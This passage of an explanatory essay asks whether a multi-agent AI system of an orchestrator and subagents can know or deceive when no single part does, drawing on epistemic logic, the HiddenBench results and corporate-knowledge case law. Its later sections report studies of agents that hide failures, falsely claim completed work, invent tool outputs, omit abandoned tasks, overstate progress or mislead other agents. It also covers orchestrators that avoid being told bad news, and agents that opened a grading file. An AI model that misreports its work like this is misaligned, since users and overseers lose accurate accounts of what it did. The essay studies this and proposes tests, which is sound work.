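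The motive also doesn't extend to the whole collection of agents, since 40 of them left the file alone. The counterfactual test would have to be applied separately to each of the 60 that opened it, to determine whether that agent would have done so if it had already known how the grading worked. If the answers varied, the motive that the engineer found would summarize what most of the 60 wanted. No single agent's plan would settle what the motive was, though an orchestrator's plan might.

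## What does the whole system know when each part knows a piece?

Knowledge, like a motive, can be spread over several agents, and the pieces may add up to something that none of them knows. Suppose subagent A again reports only "Test log checked", leaving out the 3 failures, and subagent B reports only "Contract checked", leaving out the limit of 2. The orchestrator reads these reports and C's "Delivery on time", and tells the buyer that all three checks are complete. A knows how many valves failed and B knows the limit, but no run has both numbers, so no run knows that the batch breaches the contract. ("Know" can have the same modest sense as "believe", except that one can know only what is true.) When the buyer discovers the breach, she may say that the system knew about it all along.

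### Distributed knowledge

In epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, you know something if it is true in every possibility that you can't rule out. A group has *distributed knowledge* of something if it is true in every possibility that no member can rule out. In the valve case, if everyone starts out knowing that 2 or 3 valves failed and that the limit is 2 or 3, there are four possibilities.

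| Possibility | Does the batch breach the contract? | Subagent A | Subagent B | Subagent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 failures, limit 2 | No | Rules it out | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |
| 2 failures, limit 3 | No | Rules it out | Rules it out | Leaves it open |
| 3 failures, limit 2 | Yes | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |
| 3 failures, limit 3 | No | Leaves it open | Rules it out | Leaves it open |

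A and B each leave two possibilities open, and in one of those two the batch is fine. So neither knows that there is a breach. Only "3 failures, limit 2" survives both, so the group has distributed knowledge of the breach. C makes no difference, because the delivery dates rule out none of the four. If K₍A₎ is the set of possibilities that A leaves open, and likewise for B and C, then

K₍A₎ ∩ K₍B₎ ∩ K₍C₎ = {3 failures, limit 2}.

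For every member to know something, it has to be true in every possibility in the union K₍A₎ ∪ K₍B₎ ∪ K₍C₎, because a member doesn't know a claim that is false in a possibility they can't rule out. Here the union contains all four possibilities, so the three subagents all know only what they knew about the numbers at the start.

Common knowledge is more demanding still, because everyone must know the thing, know that everyone knows it, know that everyone knows that, and so on without end. If the orchestrator told each subagent privately about the breach, all three would know of it, but A couldn't tell whether B had heard. The breach would become common knowledge if the orchestrator announced it where they could all see one another receive the message.

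Adding a member to a group never reduces the group's distributed knowledge, because the new member's information can only rule out further possibilities. But it can reduce what every member knows, and never increases it, because the new member may leave open a possibility that the others had ruled out. Adding subagents with new information therefore gives the system more information in total, but makes it harder to get any one fact to every run.

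The definition assumes that the members are right. Suppose a second subagent misreads the log and counts 2 failures. Together, the two counts rule out all four possibilities. No possibilities remain, so every statement is trivially true in all of them, including that the batch passes and that it doesn't. Intersection alone is not a sound way to combine beliefs that may be false, so someone has to decide which count to trust.

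### What distributed knowledge leaves out

If the orchestrator knew about the breach, we would expect it to give the buyer a different answer than it would for a good batch. But it tells her that the checks are complete in each of the four possibilities, so she would have read the same words if only 2 valves had failed. Logicians sometimes describe distributed knowledge as what a wise man would know if he knew everything that each member knows, but no part of the valve system has all of that knowledge.

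The definition also doesn't require any connection between the members. If B worked for a company on another continent that happened to have a copy of the contract, A and B would still have distributed knowledge of the breach. Few people would conclude that A and B together formed a larger thing that knew about it. Distributed knowledge in a group is therefore no evidence that the group itself is a knower.

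Even when the pieces come together in one place, someone still has to draw the conclusion. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (2019), the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis asks us to imagine being handed $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96, and whether we would then have at least five dollars. We have all the information we need, but most people don't know the answer until they add the amounts and get $4.94. Standard epistemic logic leaves out this step. In that logic, you know whatever is true in every possibility you leave open, which includes everything that follows from what you know. An orchestrator with both numbers in a crowded context could likewise fail to compare them.

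But the pieces can also be combined outside any run. Suppose A enters 3 in a form, B enters 2, and ordinary code compares the two fields and sends the buyer the message "Reject the batch". No run knows about the breach, just as no run reached the verdict when code counted the subagents' votes. Yet the message depends on both numbers, and the right change to either would have changed it. If whole systems can know anything, the breach is a good candidate for something that a system knows and none of its subagents does. The system that told the buyer its checks were complete had the same two numbers but no step that combined them.

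### Experiments with divided information

Social psychologists study this problem with *hidden profiles*, in which some facts go to every member of a group and each of the others goes to only one member. The shared facts favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling the private facts. According to *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), 65 studies found that human groups talked much more about shared facts than private ones, and were far less likely to find the answer than groups in which every member had all the facts. The paper draws the lesson that information spread across artificial agents is not yet available to them as a group.

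*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one of them, four agents have to choose a refuge from North Hill, East Town and West City. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has a shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and the second that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a huge fire is blocking the truck. Each private fact seems fairly harmless until it is combined with another. The right choice is North Hill, which also has a driveway.

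Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks by hand and adapted five from studies of people. GPT-4.1 generated 200 more, of which they kept 57. They kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents, answering before any discussion, were right at least 80 per cent of the time when each had all the facts and at most 20 per cent of the time when the facts were divided among them. They then tested 15 models from four families. Groups with divided information averaged 30.1 per cent after discussion, whereas single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7 per cent. The best group, running on Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1 per cent, 31 points below the same model's score with all the facts. How well a model solved the tasks alone poorly predicted how well a group of its copies did.

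People find these tasks hard too. On the three handwritten tasks, human participants were right 12.5 per cent of the time before discussion, 38.5 per cent after it, and 60.4 per cent when they had all the facts. The figures for GPT-4.1 agents were 0.8, 23.3 and 73.3 per cent. The agents were better than people at reasoning from a complete set of facts but worse at pooling the facts through discussion.

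To find out where the discussions went wrong, Li and colleagues forced every agent to state all its information in the first round. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent. So the agents could draw the right conclusion once they had all the facts, but they had failed to share them in the original discussions. Adding a secretary, an agent that summarised what the others had disclosed after each round, raised GPT-4.1's score to only 24.1 per cent, since a summary can't include a fact that no agent has mentioned.

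Agents scored higher when a short procedure required them to state facts than when they were only asked to share them. In a test on three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 46.7 per cent when told to share all their information and 36.7 per cent when told that their information differed. Under the procedure, each agent spent two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the best evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. This raised GPT-4.1's score on the 18 tasks from 3.7 to 80 per cent, and the two other models tested made similar gains.

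Larger groups generally benefited less from discussion, which added 34.8 points with three agents but only 0.6 with seven, even though every group had distributed knowledge of the answer. These figures are rough because each group size had its own tasks, in most cases only five or seven. The decline was also uneven, with groups of six gaining more than groups of five.

HiddenBench may exaggerate the problem for an orchestrator, because its agents were equals who didn't know that they had different information. An orchestrator that sent A to the test log and B to the contract knows which of them to ask for which number. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* notes that human groups also coordinate better when members know who has access to what. But an orchestrator that only assembles reports is in the same position as the secretary. An orchestrator also can't always have its subagents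 report everything they found. Each HiddenBench agent had only a handful of facts, but A's transcript may run to thousands of lines, so A has to decide what to leave out without having seen the contract.

The models in HiddenBench date from 2025 or earlier. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tested newer ones in a different setting, where agents could ask for facts they needed. In groups of ten running on Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, agents asked 96 per cent of the time and took the right final action equally often. The team succeeded only if all ten agents were right, which happened in 68.9 per cent of cases. Independent errors would produce a similar rate, since 0.96¹⁰ is about 66.5 per cent. A system that needs every run to act on the right facts can therefore fail often even when each run seldom does, whereas the valve system needs only one run, or one piece of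 code, to have both numbers.

### How courts add up knowledge

Long before AI systems delegated work to subagents, courts had to decide when a company knows something that each of its employees knows only in part. The question arises because many offences require that the defendant acted knowingly.

The best-known American case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeal decided by the First Circuit. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, went to one branch, handed a single teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports at the time. A jury convicted the bank of 31 violations but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers.

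The trial judge had told the jury that "the bank's knowledge is the totality of what all of the employees know". Under that instruction, if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it merely for negligently maintaining poor internal communications. The First Circuit upheld the instruction as necessary, because large companies divide knowledge into compartments and shouldn't be able to plead ignorance just because no single employee knew all of it.

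Adding up employees' knowledge wasn't enough to convict the bank. The jury also had to find that the bank acted wilfully, either because an employee did or because the organisation was flagrantly indifferent to its duties. There was also evidence that one person knew both the rule and the facts. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". The opinion doesn't support Diamantis's description of the case, in which separate tellers cashed the cheques and nobody knew both the rule and the facts. So the case supports the instruction more clearly than it illustrates knowledge that no employee had.

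The D.C. Circuit later refused to add up knowledge in this way in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The company, SAIC, had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials while also working for firms with an interest in the subject. Its contract required it to avoid and disclose conflicts of interest. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly submit false claims for government money. The trial judge told the jury to combine what all of SAIC's employees knew into "one collective pool of information". The jury found against SAIC, and the judgment came to about $6.5 million, of which only $78 was for breach of contract.

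The D.C. Circuit threw out the judgment under the False Claims Act and ordered a new trial. The jury instruction had allowed jurors to find that SAIC acted knowingly even if no individual knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The Act already covered companies that arrange not to find things out, because it defines knowledge to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. If a company's structure kept it from learning the facts, the government had to prove one of those to hold it liable. The judges distinguished Bank of New England partly because wrongful intent in that case had depended on particular employees.

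Diamantis thinks the existing rules err in opposite directions. Most American courts use *respondeat superior*, which credits a company with whatever any one employee knows but requires a single employee to have all the relevant knowledge. A company can exploit this by keeping its employees from sharing information. A stricter rule, which the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Toward More Efficient Corporate Knowledge* calls the control test, counts only what high-ranking staff know. The collective knowledge rule adds up what all the employees know, but this doesn't by itself produce any new conclusions. Suppose tellers at two branches each hand $5,500 to the same customer, and a third employee knows the $10,000 rule. Someone still has to recognize that it was the same customer and add the amounts. To convict, a court has to credit the bank with that inference as well. If it credits the bank with every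 such inference, it treats the bank as logically omniscient.

He proposes to credit a company with only some inferences, based on two factors. One is effort, measured by what it would cost the company to gather the information and work out the conclusion. The other is obviousness, measured by how well similar companies would do at drawing the same conclusion from the same information. The table shows what each rule would imply for the system that told the buyer its checks were complete, if we treated its runs as a company's employees.

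| Rule | Does the system know that the batch breaches the contract? |
|---|---|
| Control test | No. The orchestrator is the nearest thing to senior staff, and it has neither number. |
| *Respondeat superior* | No. It knows the number of failures and it knows the limit, but no single run knows of the breach. |
| Collective knowledge | Only if the court adds the inference to the two numbers. |
| The D.C. Circuit's reading of the False Claims Act | Only if somebody was deliberately ignorant or reckless, for example in designing the reports. |
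| Diamantis's test | Probably yes, because comparing 3 with 2 is cheap and obvious. |

But runs of a model are not employees, and courts may look instead at what a human knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a trading program that had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault at an exchange. One issue was whether the program's owner had known that the other side was trading by mistake. The program was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same result, so the majority asked what its programmer had known and found that he hadn't known of any such mistake. A court taking this approach would find little relevant knowledge in the valve case. Nobody who wrote the system's code knew anything about this batch or wrote a rule telling A to leave out the number of failures. The developers might have known only a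 general fact about the design, that reports often omit findings.

### Did the system know, or should its operator have known?

The buyer could complain that the system knew about the breach and didn't tell her. She could also complain that the operator, the person or company that runs the system, should have known that the system might miss a breach, or should have made sure that someone compared the numbers. The complaint against the operator can be justified even if neither the operator nor any part of the system knew that the batch was bad.

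The personal/subpersonal distinction supports the second complaint. The first complaint relies on an inference from what A and B had each found to what the whole system knew, but nothing the system did connects the two. Even the weaker sense of "knew" suggested by Dennett's treatment of awareness requires some run to have the information and be able to act on it. In that sense, the system knew that 3 valves had failed and that the limit was 2, but it didn't know about the breach. Drayson's distinction gives the same result. The division of work explains how the system was capable of finding out about the breach, but on this occasion it didn't.

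The answer would change if code had compared the numbers, because something about the whole system would then depend on both. So the distinction between personal and subpersonal levels leaves open the possibility that a system knows something none of its runs knows. Showing that it does requires an argument from how the whole system behaves, not just a list of what the runs contain.

Diamantis could object that we often credit people with obvious conclusions they haven't stated. If someone knows that she has a work call and a dentist's appointment at 1 p.m., we assume she knows that they clash. But that is because we expect her to have put the two together, or to do so as soon as either comes up. If she wrote them in separate diaries and then missed the call, we would be more likely to say that she should have checked. His test depends on how much effort an inference would take and how well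 others would have done. These questions help us judge whether someone took enough care, but they are less useful for working out what was available to this system when it wrote to the buyer.

They are useful questions to ask about the operator. The operator could easily require A to include the number of failures in its report, and results like those of Li and colleagues give operators reason to expect that agents will leave out facts others need. An operator who ignored repeated warnings about empty reports might be reckless by the D.C. Circuit's standard. One who had read complaints and arranged never to see another would be closer to deliberate ignorance. Whether the answer sent to the buyer could also count as fraud is a separate question.

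Sometimes neither complaint will succeed. Suppose the operator required full findings and tested the system thoroughly, but a rare fault cut off A's report before the number. The system didn't know about the breach, and the operator had no reason to suspect one. Diamantis warns on an NYU blog that rules built around employees' misconduct will protect companies from more and more liability as software takes over their decisions. A legislature that shares this worry could make operators pay for such losses whatever anyone knew, without having to pretend that the system knew about the breach.

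The claim that the system knew tends to look more convincing afterwards. An engineer reading the saved transcripts can find "3 valves failed" in one window and "Up to 2 failures allowed" in another, and she sees the breach at once. Like the logicians' wise man, she has both facts together, which no part of the system did while the buyer was waiting for an answer.

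## Can the whole system deceive if no single part does?

Suppose the orchestrator tells the buyer that the batch meets the contract, but 3 valves failed and the contract allows only 2. Subagent A's transcript records every failure. The buyer may say that the system deceived her. That complaint is more serious than saying the operator should have taken more care, and it is harder to establish, because the run that wrote the answer may have received no information that cast doubt on it.

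### What deception requires

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) defines deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one does not hold oneself. By this definition, the orchestrator deceived the buyer only if it caused her false belief, here by asserting that the batch passes, did not share that belief, and intended her to have it.

Under this definition, someone can deceive without asserting anything, for example by painting over rust to fool a customer. The deceiver also doesn't need to know the truth. If a salesman who has never looked at a car's brakes assures you that they are sound, and they turn out to be worn, he has deceived you, because he led you to believe something he didn't believe himself.

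In his later paper on AI personhood, Ward uses deception to illustrate theory of mind, the ability to ascribe mental states to others. He takes deception to involve an intention to cause false beliefs, so a deceiver needs some idea of what its audience believes. Ward finds the evidence mixed on whether language models have this ability. The best models sometimes outperform people on tests of theory of mind, but their scores depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and the details of training.

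A person who lies asserts something she disbelieves and intends her listener to believe it. Delegation can divide the assertion, the disbelief and the intention among several agents. Suppose A knows that 3 valves failed, and a new subagent, D, has the job of keeping orders moving. D urges the orchestrator to tell the buyer clearly that the batch is fine, and the orchestrator does. If D and the orchestrator both think the batch is fine, D wants the buyer to believe something false, the orchestrator asserts it, and A knows it is false, but nobody has deceived her. If D knew about the failures, it would be deceiving her through an orchestrator that believes what it says. So deception requires one agent that both disbelieves the answer and intends the buyer to believe it, but a different agent can make the assertion.

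### Four ways to mislead the buyer

The buyer could get the same false answer in at least four ways:

1. The orchestrator reads "3 valves failed" and "Up to 2 failures allowed", sees that the batch fails, and tells her that it passes so that the order will go through.
2. A finds 3 failures but reports 2, because it wants the batch to pass. The orchestrator believes A.
3. A reports "Log checked, nearly all valves passed", and the orchestrator takes this as good news without asking for the number. Neither is hiding anything.
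4. The orchestrator suspects that the log contains bad news. It tells A to confirm that the log is complete and not to list individual results. A does as it is told, and the orchestrator, which has avoided forming a view about the batch, tells the buyer that it passes.

Neither Hornsby nor Drayson discusses such cases, so the table extends their accounts. The column for Hornsby assumes that a run can have reasons.

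| Case | On Hornsby's reading | On Drayson's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator knows and conceals | A doesn't deceive. The orchestrator does. The system does only in the way that a firm does when its spokesman lies. | A doesn't deceive. The orchestrator does, and so does the system. |
| A conceals from the orchestrator | A deceives the orchestrator and, through it, the buyer. The orchestrator and the system don't deceive. | A deceives. The orchestrator doesn't. The system does only if A's aim counts as the system's aim. |
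| Each part is careless and none conceals | Neither A nor the orchestrator deceives, and nor does the system. | Neither A nor the orchestrator deceives, and nor does the system. |
| The orchestrator avoids being told | A doesn't deceive. The orchestrator does. The system does only in the way that a firm does when its spokesman lies. | A doesn't deceive. The orchestrator does. So does the system, which also contains the number that shows the answer to be false. |

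For an autonomist, deception requires somebody who misleads the buyer for a reason. If a run can't have reasons because it isn't a rational and sentient being, nothing in the system literally deceives anyone, even in the first case. The false answer would mislead the buyer as a faulty pressure gauge might. If runs can have reasons, a particular run does the deceiving, and the buyer needs a further argument to show that the system had a reason of its own.

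Drayson's distinction lets us explain the first case at the level of the whole system. We can say that the system told the buyer the batch passed because it wanted the order to go through and knew that the truth would stop it. This is a horizontal explanation, and we can give it without deciding what kind of being the system is. But the distinction doesn't establish that the explanation is true. To establish that, we need a theory that connects the system's beliefs and aims with those of its runs, such as Lycan's, on which the appropriate subagency must be in the right state. The run that speaks to the buyer is a natural choice for that subagency.

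A is a weaker choice in the second case. A clerk who falsifies invoices to cover his own mistakes doesn't give his firm the aim of falsifying invoices. A might be a stronger choice if the developers had trained it to make batches pass, because its aim would then be part of what the system was built to do.

In the careless case, Drayson can still give a vertical explanation of how the system is prone to producing false answers, because A's reports are vague and the orchestrator fills the gaps with good news. But no run aims to make the buyer believe something false. On either reading, if deception requires an intention, a system doesn't deceive when all its parts are innocent.

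### Deception without intent

Biologists describe some signals as deceptive without assuming that anyone intends to deceive. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris*, for example, imitate the mating flashes of other species and eat the males that respond. The philosopher Brian Skyrms follows this usage in *Signals* (2010), which counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically misinforms the receiver in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Accounts like this are functional, because they define deception by what a misleading signal does for the system that sends it.

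One careless answer about one batch would not meet this condition, because it isn't systematic. But suppose the developers train the system by rewarding it for the number of orders that go through. Buyers who read vague, cheerful answers tend to accept their valves, so training gradually favours subagents that leave out the failures and orchestrators that don't ask about them. Each run still follows its instructions and believes what it writes. The false answers persist because they earn a reward, just as the firefly's flashes do because they bring in food. On a functional account, this system deceives its buyers even though none of its parts does.

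Someone who thinks deception requires an intention can object that a deceiver adapts. If the buyer asks how many valves failed, an orchestrator that wants to mislead her will change the subject or make up a number. An orchestrator that is vague out of habit will probably send a subagent to count, and tell her that 3 failed. She can get the truth from the second system with one question, so different words for the two would help her. The functional account is also broad enough to include a stick insect, which benefits from misleading birds by looking like a twig.

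A functionalist can reply that the habit may do more harm than the plot, because it affects every buyer who doesn't think to ask. She can add that she is able to judge the case now, whereas her opponents must first agree on whether a language model intends anything. This last point is weaker if "intend" has the modest sense that a behavioural test can capture. She also has to say who benefits. The firefly gets a meal, but a run of a model gains nothing when an order goes through. Either the benefit is the operator's, in which case the operator may be the better candidate for the deceiver, or it is the reward that keeps the habit in place during training.

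### Armstrong v Strain

In *Armstrong v. Strain* (1952), the English Court of Appeal had to decide whether people can together commit a fraud when each of them is innocent. In 1949 a married couple bought a bungalow for £2,400. Skinner, an estate agent acting for the seller, Strain, had told them that any building society would lend £1,200 on it. Cracks soon appeared, and investigators found that the ground under the bungalow had already settled four times. Skinner didn't know the facts that made his statement untrue. Strain knew them, but he hadn't authorised the statement and didn't know that Skinner was making it.

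The couple argued that a principal and his agent are one person in law, so Strain's knowledge and Skinner's statement together made a fraud. The trial judge, Devlin J, rejected this argument. He accepted that a court may add one person's knowledge to another's, but denied that two innocent states of mind could make a dishonest one. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision. On Devlin's view, a court that combines what a company's employees know still can't find deceit if the employees made only honest mistakes.

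While still a barrister, Devlin J had distinguished an *innocent division*, in which the principal happens not to tell the agent what he knows, from a *fraudulent division*, in which he keeps the agent ignorant, hoping the agent will say something false. The principal is liable for a fraudulent division. The careless valve check is an innocent division, though there the subagent has the knowledge and the orchestrator makes the statement. It would become fraudulent if the orchestrator learned of the 3 failures, started a new subagent to write to the buyer, and gave that subagent only the delivery dates and a request for a reassuring letter.

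The judges also discussed an earlier House of Lords decision, *Pearson v Dublin Corporation* (1907), which resembles the case in which A conceals. In *Pearson*, a principal was liable for his agents' fraudulent statements even though he had innocently passed them on to the victim. The owner of a delegating system might likewise be liable for A's false count, even though the orchestrator passed it on in good faith and so was not a deceiver.

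The orchestrator that avoids being told doesn't quite fit either kind of division, because the speaker keeps itself from knowing. The law deals with such speakers through recklessness. Since *Derry v Peek* (1889), it has been fraud to make a false statement without caring whether it is true, as the salesman who never looked at the brakes did. Two of the appeal judges asked whether Skinner had been reckless in this sense, but the trial judge had not found that he was. An orchestrator that phrases its instructions to keep the number out of its context has done more than Skinner did, because it took steps to avoid learning the truth.

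At the trial in *Armstrong v Strain*, Devlin J also separated two senses of "know". In one sense, a man knows a fact once somebody has told him and he has "pigeon-holed it somewhere in his brain". In the narrower sense, he knows it only when he is fully conscious of it, and an action for deceit requires this narrower kind of knowledge. In the case where A writes the number to a shared file that the orchestrator usually reads but has skipped, the orchestrator believed that 3 valves had failed, on the memory model of subagents' reports. By Devlin J's standard, it would still not have deceived the buyer, because the fact was stored but the orchestrator did not have it in mind.

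Strain and Skinner were individuals, and one of the appeal judges, Singleton LJ, thought that companies might raise difficulties. If an officer makes a false statement while many of his colleagues know the truth, a court may conclude that he didn't believe what he said or didn't care whether it was true. But the court is still looking for dishonesty in the person who spoke.

The decision fits the view that deception requires an intention. It doesn't refute functional accounts, since the judges were interpreting one legal wrong, and other rules cover misleading people by accident. Australian consumer law, for instance, forbids misleading or deceptive conduct in trade even if nobody intended to mislead. A buyer can therefore sometimes get a remedy for what a functionalist would call deception without proving deceit as a court in 1951 understood it.

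### Reading a company's intent from its systems

Under *Armstrong v Strain*, the buyer has a weak case against an operator whose system routinely misleads people if each person who worked on it was honest. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, argues that a company has no natural mind, so it reveals and forms its states of mind through the systems of conduct, policies and practices it actually uses. Her model, which she calls *systems intentionality*, doesn't try to assemble a dishonest mind from the minds of employees.

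Her example is a cook following a cake recipe. We can see that the cook means to bake a cake, and we can assume that she knows the main steps, because otherwise she would succeed only by luck. It makes no difference whether she beats the eggs by hand, uses a food processor or has a helper do it. The helper may be daydreaming, or may follow the steps out of malice, wrongly believing that they will ruin the cake. If he performs them correctly, his state of mind is irrelevant to what the cook intends.

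Suppose the cook claims to be making a cake but produces pancakes. She can say something went wrong, and sometimes she will be right, as when the food processor breaks down. But Bant would start from the recipe the cook actually followed, which was for pancakes, and would require the cook to prove the mistake. If the cook keeps making pancakes and never changes the recipe, her claim of a mistake stops being believable. So what a system leaves out, and what its default settings do at critical moments, count as evidence of what its owner wants.

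Applying Bant's model to the valve check means examining the reporting rules rather than the runs. If A leaves out the number of failures once because of a software fault, the operator can show that the system didn't work as designed. If reports omit failures on every order and the operator changes nothing after customers complain, the model supports the conclusion that the operator intends its buyers to receive answers without that information, even though each subagent followed its instructions.

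Bant's model attributes the intention to the company. She says that automated tools can be part of a system of conduct but that code has no autonomy in its decisions, so the system is not an agent. In terms of personal and subpersonal levels, the operator corresponds to the person, and the orchestrator and its subagents are among the operator's parts. Someone who thinks that a language-model agent does make decisions could reject Bant's remark about code and still apply her test to the company. The test might even work better with less predictable tools, since it doesn't depend on what any one of them intended.

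The model may turn negligence into intent, since an operator that never looked at its reports would have the same system as one that designed them to mislead. Bant answers partly that the company may prove it made a mistake. She also distinguishes the general intention to run a system from the specific intention to bring about its results, which has to be inferred from the features of the particular system. A rule that removes failures from reports is better evidence of a specific intention to mislead than a general instruction to keep reports short.

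The idea has gained some support in Australian courts. The High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024) concerned a college whose students paid through a government loan programme. The college changed its enrolment process, removing safeguards against the known risk that people who had enrolled unwittingly or were unsuitable would still be enrolled when it could claim their fees. The case was about unconscionable conduct, not deceit. According to Bant, two of the seven judges, Gordon J and Edelman J, separately used reasoning consistent with her model to find that the college had acted knowingly and intentionally, and two others arguably agreed with Gordon J's analysis. She calls the court's endorsement partial because the court dealt only with the issues before it.

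Gordon J and Edelman J may differ on how a company's system can arise, which would matter for trained systems. Edelman J referred to systems that a company builds with the authority of the senior people who control it, while Gordon J accepted that a system can also develop organically, as a practice. If training has taught subagents to leave out failures and no manager approved this, the habit looks more like an organic practice than an authorised design. Bant prefers the wider view, because under the narrower one a company could escape responsibility by keeping its senior officers unaware.

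Bant's university, the University of Western Australia, lists other court decisions that cite her work. Its entry for *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Holista Colltech Ltd* (2024) records a citation in a case about a company's duty to disclose information to the market. The entry for *Totoev Pty Ltd v Melbourne Water Corporation* (2026) records that a judge in Victoria approved the model as a way of proving the state of mind of a public body accused of misusing its powers.

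Two weeks after that judgment, the Federal Court dealt with a claim about what Australia's corporate regulator had known and intended. As Sprintlaw's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Palmer* explains, the regulator argued that a corporation's state of mind must belong to identifiable people. The judge let the claim proceed because it identified two employees, so he didn't need to relax that requirement. Cheong finds in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine* that English law has no stable framework for fault spread through an organisation, since the traditional rules depend on identifying whose acts or knowledge count as the company's.

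### What agents leave out of their reports

There is now a fair amount of evidence that agents misreport their own work. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 widely used agents simple reading, writing and searching tasks in environments that prevented them from working normally. All 11 sometimes hid failures or claimed to have done things they hadn't, though nobody had attacked them or asked them to mislead anyone. The paper calls this "upward" deception because the agent misleads the user above it. An orchestrator is in the user's position when it reads a subagent's report, so it could receive similar false claims and pass them on in good faith.

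In one case from *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up a Gmail account. It used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In another, GLM 5.3 FlashX correctly refused a conflicting instruction while returning an Amazon purchase, but then invented tool outputs and return numbers after the real calls failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less blatant. It had to add some items on Spotify and remove others, but gave up on the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the task complete and described only the additions. That report would mislead even if every statement in it about the additions were true.

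The researchers selected these cases, so they show how misreporting happens but not how often. *DecepEval* (2026) found more deception in conditions designed to induce it than in neutral conditions, across all three kinds of task. In a cybersecurity task, an agent recognised a conflict in its work on revoking credentials but still reported the work as complete. In a coding task, an agent under pressure from an evaluation understood the defect it had to fix but overstated its progress on the basis of a few tests. This is better evidence of deception than a false report alone, because the agent's working shows that it had information that contradicted the report. It is harder to show that the agent *intended* to mislead. Training may simply have rewarded reports of success, in which case the functional account would fit better.

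One agent can also mislead another within the same system. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which a first agent received the true values of the cells in a grid and reported values to a second agent, which had no other information and chose its cells before the first agent did. Over four rounds, the first agent often misreported the values, usually by only one step (a 2 as a 1, or a 1 as a 2), which kept the reports believable. The second agent chose the inflated cells, and the first took the ones that were really valuable. This resembles the case in which A reports 2 failures instead of 3, except that the simulated agents had something to gain at each other's expense, which subagents in an ordinary delegating system need not have.

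Other failures look careless. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of search systems that delegate, describes an orchestrator that told a subagent to find economic growth figures on the World Bank's website. The site's policy on automated visitors kept the subagent out. The subagent didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way. Telling subagents to report failed retrievals brought only limited gains. The information still has to reach the orchestrator's context, and the orchestrator then has to use it properly.

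An orchestrator can fail at that second step even when the report is correct. *Lost in Delegation* quotes one that read a subagent's correct statement that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, thought the right year was 2022, and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." If the orchestrator had given a user the later date, it would have misinformed her despite having the correct one in its context, but it would have believed what it said. So an engineer who finds "3 valves failed" in the orchestrator's context and "The batch passes" in its answer can't tell whether the orchestrator concealed the failures or disbelieved the report without looking at how it reasoned between the two.

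### What a test of one model can miss

A developer usually tests a model for honesty by giving one run a task and checking whether its answer matches what that run saw. This can catch an orchestrator that conceals what it knows. It can also catch A when A reports 2 failures after finding 3, provided that the developer also checks A's report against A's transcript. In the careless case, every run may pass, because "Nearly all valves passed" is true and the orchestrator says what it believes.

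The test could also miss the false statement by omission. *AgentDecept* notes that the Spotify omission could be detected only by connecting the original request, the threatening notice and the final report. In a delegating system, the orchestrator may have the request and the report while only the subagent has the notice, and the user sees only the orchestrator's summary.

Results for a model in one setup may not carry over to another. *Lost in Delegation* warns that training meant to improve delegation would have to work across different pairings of orchestrator and subagent. For example, a subagent that writes "Some readings unclear" may be safe with an orchestrator that always asks which readings, but dangerous with one that never does. Similarly, Srinivasan and colleagues found that, on safety aims, teams behaved quite differently from single agents using the same model.

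Arranged ignorance is the hardest of the four cases to catch by testing runs separately, because A follows its instruction exactly and nothing in the orchestrator's context contradicts the answer it gives. The evidence is in how the orchestrator worded the instruction and why. An engineer could give the orchestrator the same order many times, telling it in half the runs that the supplier is reliable and in the rest that the supplier's last batch failed. An honest orchestrator should ask for the number of failures at least as often when it expects a bad batch as when it expects a good one. If it asks for the number when it expects a good batch, but only for confirmation that the log is complete when it expects a bad one, the engineer has evidence that it is avoiding the answer, even if the only false sentence in any transcript is the one that reaches the buyer.
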